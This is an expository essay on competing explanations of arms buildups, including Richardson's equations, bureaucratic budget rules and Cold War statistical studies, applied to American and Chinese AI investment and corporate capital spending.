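# Domestic and bureaucratic explanations of arms buildups, applied to AI investment in the United States and China

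## Three explanations of why states build up arms

An arms buildup is a sustained rise in the weapons and forces a state pays for. Security studies has three main explanations for buildups. The action-reaction explanation holds that a state arms because a rival has armed or seems about to. The domestic-structure explanation attributes buildups to the organizations, firms and politicians within the state that gain from military spending. The technological imperative, or technological momentum, explanation holds that technical progress itself creates pressure to build the next system, whatever a rival does.

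Scholars developed these explanations mainly for the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. With some adjustment, they also fit current US and Chinese investment in artificial intelligence (AI), where a sustained rise counts as a buildup in the same sense. Politicians in both countries often justify the spending by pointing to the other country, but it is much less clear how much of it would have happened anyway.

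### The missing counter-moves

American officials of the 1960s largely took the action-reaction theory for granted. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, argued in a 1967 speech that if either superpower enlarged its nuclear forces, the other would react, and that this drove the arms race. The theory also gave critics an argument against new weapons: if a new American weapon only led the Soviets to respond, it would add no safety, and Congress might as well refuse to fund it. A Cold War essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021) complains that critics used a "simple (and incorrect)" version of the theory in this way in 1968–70, against missile defences and missiles with several warheads, and later against the MX, a large new land-based missile.

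Read plainly, the action-reaction explanation implies a visible sequence in which one side builds up its arms and the other responds, after some time, with a buildup of roughly the same size. Calling the explanation incorrect may be too strong, but researchers in the 1970s mostly could not find this sequence in the superpowers' budgets and deployments. Their statistical methods had difficulties of their own.

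Cold War missile counts are hard to explain if each side was only reacting to the other's buildup. The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, at 1,054. The Soviet Union caught up within about three years and kept building, reaching roughly 1,600 by the mid-1970s. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, complained in 1979 that the Soviets kept building whether the United States built or cut.

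Defenders of the action-reaction explanation can reply that the Soviet buildup of the late 1960s was a slow reaction. Soviet leaders backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they had far fewer missiles than the United States, and forces ordered in 1963 would have taken years to deploy. This may well be right, but if the lag between move and counter-move can be any length, the theory will fit almost any series of budgets.

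### The framework of Buzan and Herring

The domestic-structure explanation developed because researchers failed to find these counter-moves. Barry Buzan presented it alongside the other two explanations in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987). Buzan and Herring reworked the framework after the Cold War in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998).

Buzan objected to calling every buildup an arms race. States live without a government above them, and technology keeps changing, so some investment in new weapons is ordinary prudence. He used "arms dynamic" for the whole range of such behaviour. At one end, states replace and modernize equipment to keep their relative position. An arms race, at the other end, is an intense rivalry that could lead to war. Buzan called the middle of the range arms competition, which Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*,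 describes as states adjusting to each other's changes without that intensity. The distinction matters for the domestic explanation because two states that are each modernizing on their own schedule can look much like two states in a race to an outside observer.

In the action-reaction explanation, states build up arms out of insecurity. A government cannot be sure what its neighbours intend, so it treats their arms as a threat even when the neighbours want them only for defence. Its response then worries the neighbours. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Buzan distinguishes these exchanges by three variables. Magnitude is the size of the response relative to the move, timing is how quickly the response comes, and awareness is how far the two governments understand that they are feeding the process and allow for it. All three depend on motive. A government that wants only to deter an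 attack can decide that it has enough arms, but one that wants superiority has no obvious place to stop. A state can respond with the same kind of weapon, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914, or with a different kind, such as anti-aircraft missiles against bombers.

The technological imperative explains arms buildups by the general advance of technology, without reference to a particular rival. Weapons use the same engines, electronics and computing as civilian goods, so as these technologies advance, existing weapons fall behind a general standard that nobody controls. Closing every military laboratory would not stop the process, because civilian research would still open up military options. Shkurti Özdemir suggests that the imperative is therefore less a separate model than the technological setting for the other two, much as the absence of world government is their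 political setting. Constant technical change makes governments less sure of what their rivals can do, which strengthens action-reaction. It also pushes governments to set up permanent research establishments, which then become part of domestic structure.

Buzan's 1987 book treated the technological imperative as a third model and leaned towards technological determinism, the idea that technology largely dictates what states do. In 1998 Buzan and Herring backed away from this view. Their book has chapters on action-reaction and domestic structure, followed by one called "Relating the Two Models", but none on the technological imperative. A separate model is still useful when a technology comes largely from civilian firms, because a state may then be keeping up with an industry as much as with an enemy.

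### What domestic structure consists of

The domestic-structure explanation has four components, and a buildup can draw on any of them.

The most basic explanation is permanent military research and production. A modern weapon takes a decade or more to develop, and the skills needed to build it disappear if nobody uses them. A state that wants to be able to arm must therefore keep laboratories and factories running in peacetime. Laboratories with steady funding produce designs for better weapons, and factories that finish one order need another. The political scientist James Kurth developed the point about factories into specific claims about which firms get the next contract.

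Bureaucratic politics works through the budget. Armies, navies and air forces compete for shares of it, and each tends to favour the weapons that define its role. Officials usually start from last year's figure and argue over the increase, rather than justify each programme from scratch. This gives existing programmes a large advantage over new ones and makes them harder to cancel.

Military spending is also public spending, so a government can use it to manage the economy by supporting demand in a recession, keeping a region employed or financing industries that it wants for non-military reasons. Where voters distrust industrial subsidies, it may be easiest to pay them as defence spending.

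Politicians also have electoral reasons to support a buildup. Legislators protect plants and bases in their districts. Challengers gain by accusing the government of letting the country fall behind, as John F. Kennedy did in 1960 over a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. There has to be a rival for the accusation to make sense, but it can work even if the rival has done nothing new.

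President Dwight Eisenhower gave the most famous warning about these interests in his televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, a decade before the scholars took them up. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when needed. Now the country could no longer "risk emergency improvisation of national defense", so it had created a permanent arms industry. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower accepted the need for all this but warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought," by what he called the military-industrial complex.

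The word "unsought" deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the complex requires no plot. The complex, as later writers used the term, is the shared interest of armed services, arms makers and legislators in military spending. A general who believes in bombers, a firm that makes them and a senator whose state has a bomber plant can all sincerely support buying more of them.

Eisenhower also said that a technological revolution had been "largely responsible" for the rise of the complex. Research had become costly and formal, and the federal government paid for a growing share of it. He therefore gave a second, less famous warning that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". The speech thus contains all three explanations: a hostile rival made the arms necessary, technology made the industry permanent, and the industry then acquired influence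 of its own. Eisenhower knew the pressure for higher military spending at first hand, having resisted it as president, but the speech is limited as evidence because it contains no estimate of how much the influence had added to the budget.

### Reacting to what a rival has not yet done

Long development times make these causes hard to separate. A government that waits until a rival fields a new weapon will have no counter to it for ten years. So it builds now against what it expects the rival to have later, which is an anticipatory reaction.

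Planners need to forecast a rival's weapons a decade ahead, but secrecy usually leaves them short of facts. They rely instead on their own engineers' judgement of what is technically possible, and cautious planners assume that the rival's engineers will achieve it too. Their forecast is therefore partly a projection of their own laboratories' plans. A programme designed to meet that forecast may be the one the laboratories wanted anyway, so readers of the budget cannot tell whether the rival or the laboratories prompted the spending.

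The order of events no longer helps much in explaining a buildup, because a state can react to a weapon that its rival has not yet built. If the rival later builds the weapon, the forecast looks correct, though the rival may have been responding to the programme that the forecast justified. If the rival never builds it, officials can say that their preparations deterred the rival.

The American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile shows how a buildup can outlast the threat used to justify it. One official justification was that the Soviet Union might build a nationwide missile defence, which many warheads could overwhelm. The United States began to deploy the new missiles in 1970. Two years later the superpowers signed a treaty that held missile defences to a token level, and the Soviet Union never built the nationwide system, but the United States kept deploying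 the warheads. The justification was sincere enough at the start, when intelligence about Soviet defences was ambiguous. But if the United States had been reacting only to those defences, its buildup should have slowed once the threat was gone. By then the air force and navy had other uses for the warheads, including covering more Soviet targets, and production was under way.

### The autism thesis

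Some writers went further and argued that the rival hardly mattered. This position is known as autism, a label associated with the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas. The label comes from a psychiatric usage of the time, meaning withdrawal into one's own mental world, and has little to do with autism as clinicians now understand it. In their view, the armed services, laboratories and firms within each superpower responded to one another and to their own past decisions. The image of an enemy held this arrangement together, but new information about the actual enemy made little difference to it. Two such states would build up arms for decades and look as if they were racing.

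The thesis explains the missing counter-moves well, but it has more trouble explaining why buildups begin and end. American military spending roughly tripled after the Korean War broke out in 1950, which is hard to attribute to the routines of a defence establishment that had been shrinking since 1945. Spending also fell by about a third in real terms in the decade or so after the late 1980s, as the Soviet threat faded and then the Soviet state disappeared. If spending did not depend on the rival, these changes should not have reduced it. Yet about two-thirds of the spending remained after the enemy that had justified it was gone. Other commitments, such as those in Korea and the Persian Gulf, explain some of that, and institutional habit plausibly explains some of the rest.

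Buzan treated the explanations as complementary. Few legislatures would vote the money without a rivalry to justify it, but internal forces then strongly influence what the money buys, from whom and on what schedule. The longer a rivalry lasts, the more of the response to it becomes institutional routine, so a buildup that began as a reaction to a rival can continue largely for internal reasons. Buzan therefore thought the useful question about any given case was how much of the buildup each explanation accounts for.

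A state's spending cannot always be divided into shares for each cause, because the causes can depend on each other. Suppose a programme needs both a foreign threat to win votes and a domestic industry to lobby for it. If either were missing, the programme would end, so each cause accounts for all of the spending, and attributing 60 per cent to one and 40 per cent to the other would be meaningless. A better question is how much the state would have spent, and on what, if the rival had not been there. This has an answer in principle even when the causes depend on each other.

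### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most usefully in what they lead one to expect.

| | Timing of spending | Size | Type | If the rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction | Rises after a rival's moves, or after new forecasts of them | In proportion to the rival's effort | Systems that match or counter the rival's | Spending slows too, after a lag |
| Domestic structure | Follows budget cycles, ending contracts, recessions and elections | Close to last year's figure, plus an increase | What existing services, laboratories and firms already favour | Little changes, and supporters look for a new justification |
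| Technological imperative | Follows technical advances, in several countries at about the same time | Follows the cost of staying near the frontier | Whatever has newly become possible, often from civilian research | Little changes unless technical progress slows as well |

The last column separates action-reaction most sharply from the other two explanations, but it is the hardest to observe because rivals seldom slow down for reasons unrelated to the state under study. The type of system a state buys is often a more practical clue. A state that buys an expensive system with no clear bearing on its rival's forces is probably responding to pressure at home.

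Total defence spending can make a state seem more or less responsive to a rival than it is. Shkurti Özdemir reports that Chinese defence spending rose by 110 per cent between 2008 and 2022 while American spending fell by 14 per cent. The United States was winding down wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in those years, so its total could have fallen even if it was shifting effort towards Asia in response to China.

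Anticipatory reaction also makes the explanations in the table harder to tell apart. A government that spends steadily for years because it forecasts a rival's buildup will have the same smooth budgets expected from domestic structure. Budget figures alone will rarely settle such a case. Records of who proposed a programme, and of what its sponsors wanted before the rival became a consideration, can be more informative.

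### Why the question applies to AI

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argues that the competition over AI does not meet the usual test for an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his reasons as being that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology that nobody can count like warheads, and that military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth rates of real arms races. The same work raises the possibility that states in such a competition are engaged in "parallel modernization", without truly responding to each other's moves. This idea is very close to the domestic and technological explanations of arms buildups.

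Most of the money is not military. American private investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, according to data cited in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025). A gap that wide fits poorly with the idea that American investors were matching Chinese spending dollar for dollar, though they may have been trying to preserve a lead, and the private figures exclude much of what the Chinese state spends. The paper describes an arms race and observes that countries are adding computing capacity even where the near-term purpose is unclear, but such spending is at least as good a sign of internal momentum.

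However, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that policymakers in both countries increasingly describe AI as a contest over national power and military superiority, and argues that this framing shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that a story of two countries already racing has taken hold in the United States. China, by contrast, is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

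A rival may see AI investment as a threat even when its origins are civilian. Kot (2025), in an Oxford thesis, offers an external explanation of the competition based on how easily a state can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. When the two are hard to tell apart, foreign governments have reason to guard against the worst case. A data centre built for commercial customers in Virginia could then prompt the Chinese government to respond. The American spending would have an internal cause and the Chinese response an external one, so the balance between the explanations may differ between the two countries.

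Private finance also brings in a kind of rival that the Cold War theories did not have to consider. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company that buys chips because a competitor in the same city has bought them is reacting to a rival, but for the state that competition is domestic, and it would continue if China stopped competing. Shkurti Özdemir accordingly adds private companies to Buzan's domestic structure. Her study of military AI finds that external threats and internal motives both contribute to an "arms competition" that falls short of a race, with the technological imperative as the main driver. The study covers only the armed forces, so it does not explain what drives the much larger commercial investment.

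## How researchers test internal against external causes

In the 1960s and 1970s, political scientists tested action-reaction explanations against domestic-structure explanations by comparing two equations. The first predicts a state's military spending from its rival's spending, and the second predicts it from the state's own spending the year before. The equation that forecasts actual budgets better should be closer to the truth. The method is appealing largely because it needs little more than annual spending figures, but very different causes can produce the same figures.

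### The two equations

The action-reaction equation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to work on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair, with one line for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of arms of country A, y is that of country B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time, t. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l how strongly B reacts to A's. The coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of existing arms slows each country's further growth in arms, which Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would lead each country to arm even if the other had no weapons. If fatigue outweighs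 reaction (ab > kl), the two countries settle at a stable level of arms. If reaction outweighs fatigue, both can keep building faster and faster.

Governments set budgets once a year, so researchers usually replace the rates of change with yearly steps:

x(t) − x(t−1) = k·y(t−1) − a·x(t−1) + g

The increase in A's spending this year then depends on B's spending last year, A's own burden last year and the constant grievance.

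Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published the budget rule in 1966, in a study of how American agencies get their money. In its simplest form it has two steps:

r(t) = p·s(t−1)

s(t) = q·r(t)

The agency's request for this year, r(t), is a fixed multiple, p, of the sum the legislature granted last year, s(t−1). The legislature then grants a fixed share, q, of the request. If the agency asks each year for 25 per cent more than it last received (p = 1.25) and the legislature grants 88 per cent of each request (q = 0.88), the budget grows by 10 per cent a year, whatever a rival does.

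In *Rüstungswettlauf in Europa* (1975), an article on whether Europe was in an arms race, the German political scientist Hans Rattinger explained why officials might behave this way. An agency that asks for far too much invites deep cuts, and one that asks for too little suggests it can manage with less, so a moderate increase is the safest request. Davis and colleagues had tested the rule on 56 agencies, all civilian. Rattinger expected it to fit defence even better, because salaries and multi-year orders commit much of a defence budget in advance, and nobody can derive a precise sum from a goal as vague as "national security".

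The two equations overlap. Smith points out that the coefficient a in Richardson's equation could represent fatigue, the speed at which a state adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would have the same form in each case. If k and g are zero and a is negative, Richardson's equation becomes the budget rule, and spending grows by a fixed percentage whatever the rival does.

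### Two rules that fit the same budgets

Suppose a rival spends 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years, while the state under study spends 200, 220 and 242. An action-reaction explanation could use the rule "raise spending by twice the rival's increase", which matches the state's increases of 20 and 22 to the rival's increases of 10 and 11. An explanation based on bureaucratic routine could use the rule "grow 10 per cent a year", which fits the state's spending equally well. More years of the same pattern would not show which explanation is right, because both rules would still fit exactly.

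Only a break in the rival's trend separates them. If the rival stays at 121 in the fourth year, the rules part company:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's spending | 100 | 110 | 121 | 121 |
| State, if it adds twice the rival's increase | 200 | 220 | 242 | 242 |
| State, if it grows 10 per cent a year | 200 | 220 | 242 | 266.2 |

The test is usually harder than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the state responds within the same year. In Richardson's yearly equation, the state responds to the rival's spending of the year before. That equation also fits the first three years exactly if, for example, fatigue and grievance are zero and the state raises its spending each year by a fifth of the rival's previous spending (k = 0.2). For the fourth year it gives 266.2, the same as the budget rule, because the state is still responding to the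 rival's third year. For the fifth year it gives 290.4, against 292.8 for the budget rule. The two forecasts therefore differ by less than 1 per cent a year after the rival's spending stops growing, and errors in Cold War spending data could be far larger than that.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and it affects Richardson's own work. He found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, and took this as support for his equations. Smith notes that the same growth could have come from processes inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third party. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, went further, arguing that Richardson's own figures contradict his model.

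### Forecasting American and European budgets

In *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Ostrom tested external against internal explanations of United States defence spending from 1954 to 1973. He forecast the annual total with a Richardson-type model and a model of the Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky type. Their forecasts were indistinguishable from each other and from those of a naive model, which extends the recent past without any theory of why budgets change. The tie with the naive model is the more damaging result, because it suggests that neither theory added much to the fact that one year's budget resembles the last.

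Ostrom (1978) then combined the external and internal theories in *A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process*, which divides each year's decision into four steps. The armed services first respond to the level of Soviet spending they anticipate. The president, Congress and the Department of Defense then change the size and timing of that response. The model reproduced American defense spending from 1954 to 1973 very accurately.

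Domestic events affected some steps in setting the U.S. defence budget but not others. Marra (1984) surveys this research in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* and reports that Ostrom found Democratic presidents cut the services' requests more deeply than Republicans did. Strongly negative public opinion about defence spending lowered both the services' requests and the sums Congress granted.

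This is a plausible description of how Washington makes a defence budget, but the model counts the services' forecasts as an external cause even where they reflect the services' own plans.

Rattinger (1975), in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, first estimated how fast each European country's defence spending would normally grow through bureaucratic momentum. Departures from that path could then count as reactions to the opposing alliance's spending or to tension in Europe. Momentum affected spending much more than either did.

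The German article reports results for each of 19 countries between 1950 and 1974: twelve European members of NATO and the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. In 16 of them, the correlation between one year's spending and the next was above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Only five countries (Denmark, France, Britain, Norway and Poland) showed a statistically significant reaction to the other alliance. France reacted most strongly, perhaps because it had its own nuclear force and relied less on American protection. When Rattinger split the period at 1962, momentum was stronger in the later half in 12 of the 16 countries with enough data, and no country showed a significant reaction after 1962.

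The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since almost any steadily rising series correlates with its own past. The design also favours bureaucratic momentum as an explanation. If each alliance raised its spending steadily because the other was doing so, Rattinger's method would count all of that growth as bureaucratic, and only an unexpected change could count as a reaction. Rattinger largely accepted this. He declined to call European armament "autistic", or internally driven, because a government might have built its armed forces in response to a real threat and then left their growth to routine. His results therefore explain a good deal about the size of yearly budget changes, but very little about what Europe would have spent without an opposing alliance.

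He also left out the United States, because the Korean and Vietnam wars had distorted its budgets. His finding of no Soviet reaction is therefore weak, because Soviet planners presumably cared more about American forces than about Belgian ones.

Until the early 1960s, Britain's armed services submitted estimates of what they needed. The government then began to set a ceiling on defence spending based on the state of the public finances. After that change, one year's defence budget explained almost nothing about the next year's. Bureaucratic momentum seems to have depended on a particular way of making budgets, which a government short of money could change.

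### Wohlstetter's challenge and the role of estimates

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, challenged the action-reaction explanation in 1974 in two *Foreign Policy* articles under the title "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" He disputed the popular claim that American officials habitually overestimated future Soviet forces, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviets into building more. He compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed and found that most had been too low. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic nuclear forces had been falling. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes his conclusion that officials err in both directions and that "neither misestimate entails expanding budgets or military adventurism".

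Wohlstetter's evidence seriously weakens the idea of a spiral of exaggerated fears, but it is less of a problem for action-reaction explanations in general. A government that underestimates its rival and lets its own spending fall may well be reacting to that mistaken estimate. His comparison of forecasts with deployments also provides little evidence about whether Soviet leaders were reacting to the large American lead of the early 1960s.

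American estimates of Soviet forces then rose. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. The United States had about 2,200 in the mid-1970s, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. A Soviet force that started at the American level and grew at that rate would have reached only about 7,000 in ten years. According to the research note, the resulting sense of vulnerability was largely responsible for the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

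Robin Marra counted half a dozen statistical studies that found no American response to Soviet military spending, including one by Nincic and Cusack that pointed to elections and the economy instead. Marra thought the lack of a response was odd, since American defence officials constantly said they were responding to the Soviet Union. His own model covered the fiscal years 1947 to 1980. It followed the budget from the services to the president, Congress and the Department of Defense, and tested whether each group of influences explained what the previous group had not. In this model, the decision makers responded to Soviet behaviour as well as to domestic politics and the economy.

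Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, then included both a new estimate of Soviet defence spending and public opinion in a model of this kind. They found that the United States reacted to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction directly produced a very substantial part of the increases in American military spending after 1978. This is probably the best statistical evidence for action-reaction in the American case. However, much of the supporting evidence comes from one small group; Ostrom had supervised Marra's dissertation.

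Estimates of a rival's spending plausibly work where other measures failed, because officials can react only to what they believe the rival is spending. Jacobsen (1986), in *Les dépenses militaires soviétiques ou le fardeau de la défense soviétique*, considered the official Soviet figure useless because it left out much of the spending and nobody could agree on how much. Jacobsen thought Western estimates were equally dubious and revealed more about Western politics than about the Soviet Union. If that is even half right, politics at home helped shape the estimates, and the reaction that Ostrom and Marra measured has an internal cause as well as an external one. Their equation cannot separate the two because it takes the estimate as given.

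### Why a null result is weak evidence

A study that finds no reaction to a rival's spending may have missed one, most often because both sides' budgets share a trend. When the budgets rise together, a country's own spending last year predicts this year's so well that it leaves little for the rival's spending to explain.

Statistical bias can make momentum look even stronger. Budgets contain disturbances, such as the cost of a war, that last for several years. Rattinger gives a formula for the bias that results when an analyst ignores this persistence and relates spending only to its own past. If a is the true carry-over of spending from one year to the next, and ρ is the carry-over of the disturbances, the estimate of a tends towards (a + ρ)/(1 + ρa). If both are 0.5, the estimate approaches 0.8 as the analyst adds more years of data, and the extra 0.3 looks like bureaucratic inertia. The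 bias shrinks considerably once the equation includes other influences on spending.

Short data series are also a problem because an equation with many variables will fit a few points almost perfectly whether or not it is correct. With six observations and four explanatory variables, Rattinger notes, a model must account for more than 99 per cent of the variation to be statistically significant at the usual level, a threshold so high that the test would miss most real reactions.

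A test can also miss a state's reaction to its rival if it assumes the wrong form of reaction. A state may match its rival's increases and ignore its cuts, or spread its response to one new weapon over several years. Most early models assumed that increases and cuts had equal and opposite effects, and that the whole response came after one fixed delay. Rattinger proposed equations that relax these assumptions. One describes a state that reacts to the arms it expects its rival to have, and another describes a state that reacts to actual arms but can close the gap only gradually. Some versions of these two ideas lead to equations with the same variables, so even a good fit may not show which idea is right.

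Budget totals can also hide changes in the kind of weapons a state buys in response to a rival. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, found that Soviet planners responded to advances in the quality of American weapons, while the number of weapons the Soviet Union built depended mainly on the defence industry's need for continuous production. Marra adds that last year's budget may seem to explain so much of this year's partly because researchers study totals instead of yearly changes.

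In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), the British-American strategist Colin Gray thought that large shifts in American spending eventually affected total Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces also adapted to the fine technical details of American weapons. He saw little reaction between these two levels, in major programmes. His view rests on historical judgement and fits poorly with the null results for total spending, but he and the Pentagon study agree that the answer depends on what one measures.

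Finally, the relationship itself may change. The best-known case of a stable Richardson-type process is military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997. Smith reports that it seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) treats structural stability, meaning whether the coefficients stay the same over time, as one of the main issues in estimating such models. An equation that averages over two different periods can miss a strong reaction in one of them.

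Positive results also deserve some suspicion, because researchers can keep adjusting the measure of arms, the exchange rate, the delay and the control variables until a reaction appears or disappears. Smith concludes that the evidence for stable Richardson-type equations is limited.

### Other evidence, and its use for AI

These difficulties are all worse for AI. The current investment boom began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are only about four annual observations, compared with the 25 that Rattinger had for most countries. Quarterly company accounts provide more data points but little more independent information, because a single data-centre project can run through many quarters. American and Chinese investment have both been rising, and in that situation the two rules in the worked example fit equally well. The categories of spending also differ, since company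 spending dominates in the United States and the state has a larger role in China. A regression on such data could easily produce a null result or an impressive fit, but neither would be strong evidence about whether the causes are internal or external.

Of the available evidence, decision records come closest to showing what officials had in mind. Trachtenberg and colleagues used declassified documents and interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials, most of whom rejected the idea that American programmes had driven Soviet ones. The interviews need careful handling because many of these officials had run or defended the programmes, and the study set out to answer critics of American nuclear policy. The study also describes American programmes as efforts to preserve deterrence against a Soviet buildup, which implies that the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union. The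 Pentagon's history of the competition up to 1972, which the study quotes, is more cautious. It describes "complex patterns of mutual influence" and concludes that a detailed look at the sequence of events supported no sweeping generalization.

Such records are partly available for AI. American companies explain their spending to investors, and lawsuits sometimes make internal messages public within a few years. Government deliberations in both countries will mostly stay secret for much longer, especially in China. Public statements are plentiful but less useful, because an official or executive asking for money has reason to mention the rival whatever the real motive.

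The most practical test for AI is to examine how spending changes around a shock, which can produce the break in trend that ordinary budget series lack. Rattinger gives two Cold War examples, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Both times, Warsaw Pact spending rose well above its trend, and spending by the main European members of NATO then moved to a clearly higher level. In AI, the American export controls of October 2022 and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 are shocks with exact dates. Large American companies also publish forecasts of their capital expenditure, so an analyst can compare a company's plans just before and just after a shock. The method works less well when several events fall close together, as they often do in AI, or when a company had already contracted for its next few years of construction.

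Researchers can most directly test what a country would have invested without its rival by comparing it with countries that have no such rival. If countries with no superpower rival raised their AI investment at the same time and at a similar rate, the technology itself would be the more likely cause. Military economists have long compared many countries' budgets in this way, though Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, question whether it is meaningful to speak of an "arms race" in such data. The comparison is feasible but rough for AI. Britain, Japan and the Gulf states invest in AI, but they rely heavily on American chips and cloud services, and some invest because they fear depending on the two leaders. None has companies on the scale of the largest American ones. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining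 the timing of AI investment than for estimating how much the United States or China would have invested without their rivalry.

Researchers also look for spending that does not match the stated threat, such as the multiple warheads that the United States kept deploying after the 1972 treaty. To apply this test to AI, an analyst must first work out what the threat would require. If the main worry were Chinese military use of AI, for example, one would expect military applications and protecting models from theft to be funded before consumer products. An analyst can check this fairly easily for particular projects, using budgets and product announcements. Checking AI investment as a whole is much harder, because the same chips can serve an advertising business or an army, so almost any purchase of them can be presented as a response to the rival.

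## Who pays for AI in the United States and China

Total AI investment in the United States or China combines spending decisions made by very different people. A cloud executive in Seattle, a venture capitalist in San Francisco, a Pentagon programme manager and the mayor of an inland Chinese city may all pay for similar chips, but they have different goals and answer to different people. To find out whether a rival influences this spending, researchers therefore have to start by identifying who decides on each part of it.

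### American companies, investors and agencies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft make by far the largest spending decisions. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply) exceeded $416 billion in 2025. That was 66 per cent more than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly tally by the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending up to the end of September at over $515 billion.

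Most of the four companies could once easily pay for their AI investment out of earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. If that continues, lenders and shareholders will have more say over how fast the companies build.

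Outside investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. The figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The total covers private financing, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and leaves out takeovers and stock-market listings.

Federal spending on AI research is much smaller than these sums. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's account of its computing research, estimates that agencies had $2.36 billion in fiscal year 2025 for research mainly about AI. About $1.60 billion went to agencies outside the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Among those agencies, the National Science Foundation had the most, with $549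 million, followed by the Department of Energy with $401 million and the National Institutes of Health with $289 million.

For 2026 the White House requested less, $1.83 billion across all agencies. Its headline request for AI research that year was $2.8 billion, presumably because that figure also includes the AI crosscut, NITRD's term for AI work within projects mainly about something else.

The US government also buys AI. An article in the magazine Al Majalla, *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), puts federal AI contracts at over $7 billion in 2026. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, so if the figures are comparable, annual spending has risen steeply.

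The largest public sums are for military autonomy. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Together with defences against drones, the request exceeded $74 billion. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, describes this as triple the 2026 level, which implies roughly $25 billion that year. The figure overstates spending on AI for drones because much of the money would pay for aircraft, interceptors and supplies. It also excludes military AI unrelated to drones.

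### Chinese companies, funds and governments

The biggest Chinese spenders are also technology companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion renminbi (RMB) and Alibaba's was RMB 50.5 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent RMB 126 billion (about $19 billion) in the second quarter, 95 per cent more than in the first, according to an earlier report on the same portal, 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

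These figures imply spending of about RMB 320 billion (a little under $50 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, excluding Baidu's third quarter. The four American companies spent more than ten times as much in the same months. The gap has been widening. Jefferies found that Chinese cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by 30 per cent in the four quarters to June, while their American peers raised theirs by 76 per cent.

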